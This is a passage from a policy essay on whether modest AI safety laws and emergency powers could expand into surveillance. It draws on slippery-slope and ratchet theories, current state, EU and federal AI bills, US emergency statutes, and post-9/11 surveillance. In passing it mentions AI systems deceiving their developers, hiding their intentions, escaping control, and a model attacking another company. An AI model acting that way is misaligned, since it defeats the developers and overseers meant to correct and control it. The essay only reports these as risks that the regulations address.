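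Winning one law can also make a movement look stronger to legislators, which helps it win the next. After the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill on gun control in 1991, supporters expected further victories because the gun lobby no longer looked invincible. Volokh thinks such momentum is more likely to lead to further measures if the movement's leaders already support a broader one, or if the first is too weak to achieve their stated goals. Both conditions apply to parts of the AI safety movement. Some people who welcome disclosure rules would prefer to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Amodei writes that the early measures Anthropic supported, including transparency laws, "are not enough".

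Volokh concludes that voters who can't investigate every proposal may reasonably oppose even small ones from a group whose larger aims they reject. He admits that this can deprive everyone of a good law, and that defeating a modest measure can make a harsher one more likely if the defeat enrages a public that wants action. This second point is very close to the argument for early oversight. Volokh weighs it against the risk that small measures build momentum for larger ones, and does not claim that either risk is usually greater.

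### The ratchet and its critics

None of these mechanisms needs a disaster, but the economist Robert Higgs made crises central to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), his history of the growth of American government. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank where Higgs was a senior fellow, says he argued that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to government growth.

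In an article for Econlib, Higgs explains why a government does not fully shrink back after a war or depression. Some of the powers it took remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also change what people expect from government. Many Americans who opposed "big government" in 1930 accepted it by 1945, and in 1946 Congress committed the federal government to managing the economy. Later governments therefore find it easier to use similar measures in peacetime.

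Higgs's article includes these figures for government spending as a percentage of gross domestic product.

| Year | United States | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 1920 | 12.1 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| 1937 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 1960 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| 1980 | 31.4 | 43.0 | 60.1 |
| 1996 | 32.4 | 43.0 | 64.1 |

Britain fits the ratchet well, since the government's share of the economy doubled across the First World War and never returned to its old level. Sweden is a poor fit because, as the economist Tyler Cowen points out in a passage quoted on Econlib, it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Sweden's government grew most between 1960 and 1980. Higgs himself gives other causes of growth, including industrialization, organized interest groups and the spread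 of socialist ideas.

Spending is also a poor measure of surveillance. Higgs distinguishes a government's size from its scope and its power to coerce. A law that lets the police read private messages, for example, may hardly change the budget. Not every measure of size has grown quickly, either. The Independent Institute reports that federal employment rose from 1.9 million people in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024, more slowly than the American population, though state and local employment grew far more.

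The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets emergency powers rise but prevents them from falling again. They think changes in technology and population explain the long-term growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. They also point to the growth of individual rights as a trend in the opposite direction.

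One possible mechanism appears in Volokh's camera example, where voters who objected only to the expense have no reason to remove cameras the city has already bought. The system therefore stays, even though a majority would not have chosen it at the start. This is most likely with surveillance that costs a lot to build and little to run. The mechanism does not explain why a government would keep a power that is expensive or unpopular to use.

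In *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accept that emergencies widen what is politically possible. Tushnet had argued that this happens because an attack gives officials new information about a danger and loosens the political limits on those who already wanted more power. Posner and Vermeule answer that the results are often good. They credit the Civil War with the emancipation of American slaves and the Great Depression with social security, and they see no reason to think that politicians have worse motives in an emergency. Their examples show that crises can produce valuable reforms, but none of these reforms is a surveillance program, so they offer little reassurance about the danger that worries civil libertarians.

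Higgs's history supports advocates of modest oversight at least as much as it supports the critics of AI policy who sometimes cite the ratchet against them. He describes governments taking new powers during crises and keeping some of them. If governments behave this way, an AI catastrophe would probably lead to intrusive measures that outlast it, which is the second premise of the early-oversight argument. A disclosure law passed in a calm year is not an example of crisis growth, so to show that it would expand, a critic needs Volokh's mechanisms or Higgs's account of growth outside crises.

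Early rules could still have some value even if emergency powers do not ratchet upward. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would choose to give them. A government might have good reasons for reading people's messages after a catastrophe, and people would still lose their privacy. But if Posner and Vermeule are right that emergency powers can fall as easily as they rise, that loss would not last as long, and preventing it would be worth less.

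Some recent American scholarship leans toward Higgs's view. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" that the executive can use at will, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

### Emergency powers without an emergency

Fear of a disaster might be enough to trigger the response that the advocates expect after one. Kevin Frazier warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Cato Institute, 2026) that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs.

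This danger doesn't depend on an earlier AI law, so rejecting laws like California's SB 53 would not remove it. An ordinary statute with narrow duties might reduce it by giving worried officials another option. But advocates who describe mass casualties to win support for a disclosure rule also spread the fear that concerns Frazier, and they cannot control how others use it.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) offer a way to judge how far a measure departs from normal government. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary rules. They look for three marks of extraordinary intervention:

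- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before there is clear evidence of that harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that somebody else misuses.
- It avoids the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure needs a stronger justification the more it anticipates harm, restricts developers, and bypasses the legislature. A statute that requires safety plans and incident reports anticipates harm to some extent, but it restricts developers very little and goes through a legislature. A licensing statute anticipates harm and restricts developers much more clearly. An emergency order that blocked a model because of what its users might do could do all three. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary evaluations before release as relatively mild and export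 controls on AI chips as modest. They also count transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of their debate support, so their position does little to help someone who opposes modest oversight.

Some critics object to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI abilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent. Developers know the main techniques, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that blocked one dangerous model would therefore soon have to deal with others like it. It might restrict downloadable models, then online access to capable ones, then what researchers may publish. Volokh would call this an enforcement-need slope, in which people who were lukewarm about a rule support harsh enforcement because they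 dislike seeing anyone flout it.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to state in advance where they would stop, for example, whether they would restrict downloadable models, require approval for every release, or limit AI researchers' travel. If supporters cannot answer, critics have good reason to expect the supporters' demands to grow as AI becomes more capable.

The historical evidence is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan say that terrorism with dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance. But after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making instructions online, and Congress eventually passed a much narrower law. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions.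 Controls can therefore shrink even when security agencies want them, though the encryption restrictions fell partly because people fought them in court.

### Resilience as another kind of early action

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on resilience. Society dealt with computer worms without restricting computers. Companies paid researchers to report flaws, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster. For years, free tools have found security flaws far faster than people can, and both defenders and attackers have used them. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same protection for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often can't afford it. Against biological attacks, they recommend checks on orders of synthetic genetic material and better tracking of access to dangerous substances.

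They argue that governments must either invest heavily in resilience now or resort later to extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective". This is a rival form of the early-oversight argument. They also predict that neglect will lead to harsher controls, but they put protecting the likely targets ahead of limiting the AI models.

Resilience can reduce the damage from any model, including one from a developer that ignores the law. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time after the internet spread, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run. They say governments have done so little to build resilience because it takes money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Their alternative therefore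 depends on a kind of government that they find lacking.

Resilience also involves some surveillance. Tracking who obtains dangerous materials means identifying people, which is the fourth degree of intrusion and goes further than requiring a company to publish a safety plan. The checks affect few people and may well be justified, but supporters of resilience should face the same question about where the checks would stop.

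The two approaches are compatible. Hospitals and software companies can use test results and incident reports to learn what to prepare for, and better defenses give frightened officials less reason to watch everybody.

### Tyranny as the price of a pause

The most serious warnings about lasting tyranny concern a pause in AI development. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of a long pause, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

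Barnett thought even a temporary pause might become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear program for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. An AI pause could be especially hard to end if developers first had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. But Barnett also mentioned moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one scientists adopted on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

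Barnett's argument about tyranny rests on falling costs. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. Researchers also keep finding ways to train AI with less computing. By one very uncertain estimate, the amount needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. If both trends held for ten years, a model that cost $100 million to train at the start would cost about $1,000 or less at the end. A government that wanted to keep everyone from building that model could begin by watching a few companies, but would eventually have to watch almost anyone with a computer. It would also have to stop researchers from sharing ideas, and would need other countries to do the same. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police state.

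He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and he said he would accept even that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence fell well short of that. Other opponents of a pause add that permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Little of this applies to modest oversight, and Barnett wrote that many other forms of AI regulation may be desirable. A pause has to stop everyone from building AI above a fixed level of ability, so it must cover more people as that level gets cheaper to reach. Disclosure and testing apply to the most capable current models, which only a few companies can afford to build. If one small developer escapes these rules, the others can still publish their plans and test their models, but a single violation may defeat a pause.

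Whether a law continues to exempt small developers depends on its wording. A threshold based only on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model would cover more developers every year as computing got cheaper, without any new vote. The cost threshold in the amended SB 1047 would have kept small developers out.

A global system for tracking AI chips falls between the two. It can begin with a few large data centers, but it creates the registers and inspection powers that make wider monitoring cheaper. Its supporters therefore need to answer Volokh and Barnett more fully than supporters of a disclosure law do.

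### Anthropic's changing proposals

Anthropic's move from supporting transparency laws to proposing that government be able to block releases is a useful test of whether early controls grow. The company backed the laws in California and New York in 2025 and the one in Illinois in early 2026, and Amodei proposed the blocking power in June 2026. The outside tests he wants would apply to every model above a computing threshold and cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He compares this to how regulators certify airplanes.

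Amodei writes that Anthropic did not ask for this earlier because detailed rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 could have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic found this problem in its own voluntary safety policy, under which the company could spend nearly all its effort meeting rigid requirements that hardly mattered. He hoped disclosure would provide evidence for more precise laws, and he thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview now justify such laws.

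Two facts support Amodei's view that the change is a response to evidence. First, the decisive evidence was what the model could do, and he does not credit any report that the transparency laws required, so the new proposal might well have followed without them. Second, he notes that the Trump administration, which had generally preferred light regulation, also moved toward a larger government role. The laws are less likely to be the cause if people who did not favor them reached a similar conclusion.

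Amodei's account also gives the critics evidence. He says advocates chose early measures partly to speed up a later reaction, which makes the next step easier in the way Volokh describes. He now asks lawmakers to lay the foundations for a still faster response. He also expects that more aggressive rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than airplanes. That comparison gives a rough idea of when he would want those rules, but it is too vague to use in deciding whether that time has come. He does not say what the rules would be or where they would end.

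Both accounts can be true at once, since new evidence may justify a rule that an earlier law made easier to pass. The change looks more like a response to evidence than a slope if:

- advocates said beforehand which finding would justify the stricter rule, and testers outside the companies then made that finding;
- the same finding persuades people who opposed the earlier rule;
- advocates state what they would refuse to support even if the danger grew;
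- the controls loosen if the danger turns out to be smaller, or if defenses improve.

Amodei meets these conditions only in part. He limits the blocking power to four risks and asks for protection against political favoritism, which satisfies some of Kapoor and Narayanan's demands. But an explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than a trigger published in advance, and he names no condition under which the government would give up the power. A law could do better by including a sunset clause and letting officials block a release only after independent testers confirmed a specified ability.

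Licensing, which Anthropic has moved toward, could also create pressure for surveillance. If officials blocked a model and a similar one appeared months later as a free download, they would have to either accept that the block had failed or start controlling who may download and run AI models.

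## Whom the AI rules would watch, and what emergency powers already allow

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois do not give officials the authority to control who may download an AI model, and the main federal bills of late 2026 would regulate the companies that build the models. Emergency laws that Congress passed long before modern AI existed come closer to providing that authority.

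### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

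A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. The report gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it briefly and states whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, none of which identifies a user. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, however, the developer must alert a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. When the danger comes from a customer, a useful warning would probably name that customer. Such an emergency warning is the most likely way for SB 53 to pass information about a private person to the state. The law, which has no sunset clause, lets state officials share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and federal agencies but exempts the reports from public-records requests.

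SB 53 leaves out the strictest parts of SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. It also omits the earlier bill's customer-identification rule. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed in his veto message, which the committee quotes, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

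New York scaled back its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers who spent over $100 million on training to keep "appropriate" safeguards against disasters killing more than 100 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could have sued violators for $10 million to $30 million. The law professor Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, considered even that version very light-touch because companies would choose their own safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with legislators on a text much closer to California's. Developers will publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for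 later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027 and has no end date.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Salib's case for the RAISE Act resembles the early-oversight argument, though he was defending good regulation, not privacy. He observed that critics such as Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball wanted targeted rules on catastrophic risk but kept opposing the actual bills. He wrote that their complaints about vague terms and thinly staffed regulators would apply to almost any law, and that rejecting a fairly good bill usually leads to a worse one or to none. He also expected no federal action on AI safety anytime soon. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, but several serious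 bills were pending.

The California and New York proposals both lost powers before becoming law, which is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that such powers will grow. But critics mainly fear growth after a law passes, and these laws are too new to provide evidence about that.

### The EU AI Act

European officials have more power over developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model itself, and require a developer to restrict it or take it off the market. It does not approve models in advance, as a licensing system would. The Commission can raise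 or lower the computing threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act has no general expiry date.

The same Act limits some surveillance. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, and normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. These limits would be weakest after a disaster. The listed purposes include preventing a foreseeable terrorist attack, police may start before getting approval in urgent cases, and the Act does not apply to national security.

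### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act and was introduced seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

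According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the July version would require every developer above 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

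The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would require them to consider an increase at least every two years. Extending the duties to small companies would therefore take another vote in Congress, which is a stronger protection against that kind of expansion than the EU's adjustable threshold.

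The federal text defines an incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal text covers any loss of control and any theft of a model, even if nobody is hurt. That would give officials much more useful warning. It also gives critics a small but real example of a second law reaching further than the first, though the broader definition doesn't add any reporting about users.

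The bill's emergency power is unusually detailed. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

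According to Trahan's summary, this would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The early-oversight argument usually depends on the hope that officials with a moderate power will not look for a harsher one, but this law would forbid them to use another. However, a president might cite a different reason for restricting a model, such as a foreign threat. The clause also protects AI models, not people, so it would not stop any agency from watching people.

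Some safety advocates dislike limits of this kind. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and objected that it arguably made stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. This objection complicates the argument for early oversight, because a law that removed some of the president's existing powers would protect liberty more than one that left them untouched, but might also leave a dangerous model running.

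### Three stronger federal proposals

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte did not formally join the new version. Two more ambitious proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, appeared in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, none would override stronger state laws.

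Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be a licensing law, requiring companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would test the models.

The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so the bill would in effect require a license. Companies would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and could require human oversight of AI research.

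*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, describes the bill's emergency authority as a targeted power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and his colleagues point out that the Secretary would get this power almost at once, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, officials would be able to halt models without the test results that could help them choose which ones. This gap is a problem for anyone who hopes early rules will make officials' reactions more precise.

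The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Barnett's warning about what it would take to enforce a long pause also applies to this bill.

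The table places each measure on the scale of intrusion. It includes one proposal that reaches customers, a federal identity rule for cloud computing.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Strictest degree | Who must provide information | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 1. Disclosure | Developers | The public and the Office of Emergency Services |
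| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | 1. Disclosure | Developers | The public and a new state office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted | 1. Disclosure | Developers | The public and the state |
| EU AI Act | In force | 2. Testing, with power to withdraw a model | Developers | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In committee; since revised | 2. Testing, with temporary power to block a model | Developers | The public, Commerce Department, assessors and interested state attorneys general |
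| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | 3. Licensing in effect | Developers | Government evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | 3. Licensing | Developers | Commerce Department and independent testers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Stricter than 3: prohibition | Developers | Enforcing officials |
| Cloud identity rule | Proposed in 2024 | 4. Identification | Cloud customers | Cloud companies, and the Commerce Department |

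Between 2025 and the end of 2026, the leading proposals moved from the first degree to the third. They have become much stricter for companies, but the AI safety bills among them have come no closer to identifying members of the public. SB 1047, which did include an identity rule, predates them all.

### How the rules could reach ordinary users

The federal government's plan for identity checks on cloud customers began as an emergency measure. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The order relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Companies would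 also have had to determine which customers were foreign, so Americans would have faced at least some checks.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a second duty for cloud companies, which would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. The identity rule was still a proposal that year.

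Both sides can cite this history. The most intrusive measure in the table came from emergency powers, under a president who generally opposed AI regulation, roughly as defenders of early oversight would predict. But officials concerned about AI safety then built on that measure, as one would expect from Volokh's cost mechanism.

A bill in the 2023–2024 session of the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing, but it lapsed when the session ended. Other proposals would make exported chips report their location, which would track hardware more than people.

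Some rules aimed at developers could also expose users. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would have access to a company's unredacted materials and records "at any time", and Trahan's summary mentions no exception for customers' conversations. Assessors will rarely need those conversations to judge a safety plan, but they might ask for them when investigating misuse. The SAFE AI Act would put government employees inside companies that hold a great many people's private questions. Its liability rules could also encourage companies to keep records of users' requests for longer, as evidence in case of a lawsuit. Congress could address most of this with one sentence barring evaluators from seeing identifiable users' data without a court order.

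### What a president can already do

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare a national emergency without the consent of Congress. The Act does not define an emergency. It grants no powers itself, but a declaration lets the president use powers in other statutes, provided he specifies which ones. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that catalogs these powers, counts about 150. All but 13 become available when the president declares an emergency, and the other 13 require a declaration by Congress.

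An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents do routinely. The emergency behind the cloud rule dates from 2015. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of each house.

Most of the 150 powers have little to do with AI or surveillance. Four other bodies of law matter more here, and two of them do not require a declared emergency.

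**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977)** allows a president to block or regulate transactions in which a foreign person or country has an interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad. The president can also make companies keep and hand over records of those transactions. After an AI-assisted attack, a president could use the Act to cut foreign customers off from American models or to order identity checks. The Act does not allow the president to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the exchange of information materials such as films and publications. Courts have not accepted every use of the Act. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on these exceptions when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

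**Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934** lets the president close or take over communications facilities. For radio stations, which may include mobile networks, he must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "public peril" or another national emergency. For wired networks, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war. No court has decided how the section applies to the internet. A shutdown could be devastating, but the section does not authorize anyone to read what people send.

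**The Defense Production Act (1950)** lets the government make companies fill its orders before other customers' and demand information about industries important to national defense. The president can use it without declaring an emergency. Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations and on their safety tests. His order imposed something close to today's state disclosure laws without a vote in Congress, and his successor revoked it the same way. Stretching the Act to cover users' private conversations would be hard to defend in court. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done dozens of times.

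**Foreign-intelligence surveillance law** comes closest to the fifth degree, monitoring. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to get a special court's approval before spying on a person in the United States, by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency the Attorney General can approve the surveillance for up to seven days before applying to the court. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including what Americans write to them, and makes American companies help. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which may include some data centers that run AI models. Congress has repeatedly set Section 702 to expire, and renewed it in 2012, 2018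 and 2024.

A disaster would also weaken everyday privacy protections. Federal law usually forbids communications companies from giving the government their customers' messages without legal process, but they may do so voluntarily if they believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger. Courts also allow some searches without a warrant when police cannot safely wait. An AI company whose model had just contributed to an attack would have strong reasons to cooperate.

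### How wide the gap is

The emergency powers could affect ordinary people far more than the AI bills would. The bills collect information about models from at most a few dozen companies. A president acting under existing law could identify foreign customers, monitor messages between foreigners and Americans, and shut down mobile networks. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill proposed days after an OpenAI model attacked another company. Even that bill targeted models, which it would have let the government shut down or restrict.

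But the emergency powers also fall well short of the surveillance that the early-oversight argument predicts. No power described here clearly lets a president monitor the messages of most Americans. How far he could go depends heavily on the kind of disaster:

- If an American company lost control of its own model, the laws on foreign transactions and foreign intelligence would offer him little. His powers would mostly reach the company.
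- If foreign attackers used a model, or stole one, both laws would become available, and Americans who had been in contact with the suspects could come under surveillance.
- If an American with no foreign ties used a model to kill people, investigators would have to rely on ordinary criminal law and the exceptions for urgent danger.

Mass domestic monitoring would therefore probably require either a new statute or a president willing to break the law and courts slow to stop him. The argument's second premise, that governments would respond to a catastrophe with intrusive surveillance, depends more on how a frightened Congress would vote than on existing legal powers.

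For AI companies, the difference between the MONITOR Act and the emergency powers is much smaller, and the Act may be more restrictive. It would require approval for every advanced model, whether or not a disaster has occurred. Someone who cares mainly about the freedom to build and release AI could reasonably prefer the emergency powers, which a president might never use against a company, to a license that the company would always need. Ball and many other critics are most concerned with this freedom, and comparisons with mass surveillance do not address that concern.

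Passing one of these bills would not remove the older powers either. If Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act and a catastrophe still followed, the president could use both the new law and the emergency laws. The July FRONTIER Act is an exception for restrictions on models. Building on that example, a law written to protect the public from surveillance might ban the use of safety reports to identify users and end any emergency program to monitor AI customers unless Congress approved it within a few weeks.

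## Surveillance after terrorist attacks and the pandemic

Governments have not yet faced an AI catastrophe, so the closest evidence of how they would respond comes from terrorist attacks and COVID-19. The relevant questions in each case are which rules already existed, what the government added and how quickly, whether officials had drafted the measures earlier, and which measures the government later dropped. The American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, is the most instructive because the United States already had a law and a special court to control domestic intelligence surveillance.

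### American rules before 2001

In 1972 the Supreme Court barred the government from wiretapping domestic organizations for national-security reasons without a warrant. It did not decide whether the same rule applied to foreign powers and their agents. A Senate investigation then revealed that the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had spied for years on civil-rights leaders and antiwar activists. Congress responded in 1978 by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a court to hear the government's applications for surveillance. Its judges met in secret and heard only the government's lawyers, but they ruled on each target separately.

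By 2001 investigators could also ask the court for business records. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that they could get these only from transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle-rental companies. They also needed specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent.

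### The PATRIOT Act

Two days after the attacks, the Senate debated a first set of surveillance measures for about thirty minutes and passed them. The broader PATRIOT Act followed, and President Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks. Wong (2005), in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, reports two hearings on the administration's proposals, a four-hour limit on the Senate debate and no conference committee, where the two chambers usually reconcile their bills. Viet Dinh, a Justice Department official who helped write the Act, rejected the charge of haste and said the administration had listened to people worried about civil liberties.

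Congress could move so fast partly because much of the bill had been proposed before. *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a letter by a New York Law School professor published by the History News Network, recalls that many observers saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that had already failed. The professor opposed the Act, but the history of roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, supports the point. The Clinton administration asked for wider use of them after the Oklahoma City bombing, but Congress left this out of its 1996 terrorism law. Congress loosened the rules for criminal cases in 1998, and in 2001 the PATRIOT Act allowed roving wiretaps in intelligence cases too. This is close to what Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts.

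Section 215 of the Act replaced the four kinds of business record with "any tangible things". At first investigators only had to state that they wanted the records for an intelligence or terrorism investigation, but Congress later required reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant. In 2004 Congress also added the "lone wolf" provision, which let investigators target a foreigner involved in terrorism without showing a link to any foreign group.

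Opponents did win a sunset clause, and the Department of Justice listed sixteen provisions that would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. But the clause, which the Congressional Research Service set out in *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2005), left many surveillance sections permanent from the start. These included the sections allowing secret searches that police disclose only afterwards and the internet-address tracking whose debate Volokh described. Investigators could also keep using an expired power in any investigation that had begun before the deadline.

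In February 2003, seventeen months after the attacks, the Center for Public Integrity (2003) published a leaked Justice Department draft of a sequel to the Patriot Act. The draft would have widened domestic surveillance again and reduced judicial review. The administration never introduced it as a bill, although some of its ideas reached later laws. This time, people outside the government had time to read the text.

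### Collection outside the law

While Congress was still debating the PATRIOT Act, Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect, without the court's approval, the contents of some international calls and emails and bulk records of telephone calls and internet messages. David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, told Congress that the president renewed the bulk telephone collection every thirty to forty-five days until early 2006 (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*).

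The New York Times revealed President Bush's warrantless surveillance program in December 2005. Inspectors general from five agencies later examined it. They found that it had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a newspaper summary that Speaker Emerita Pelosi's office reproduced in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). They also criticized the Justice Department memos used to justify it, as the National Security Archive noted in *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

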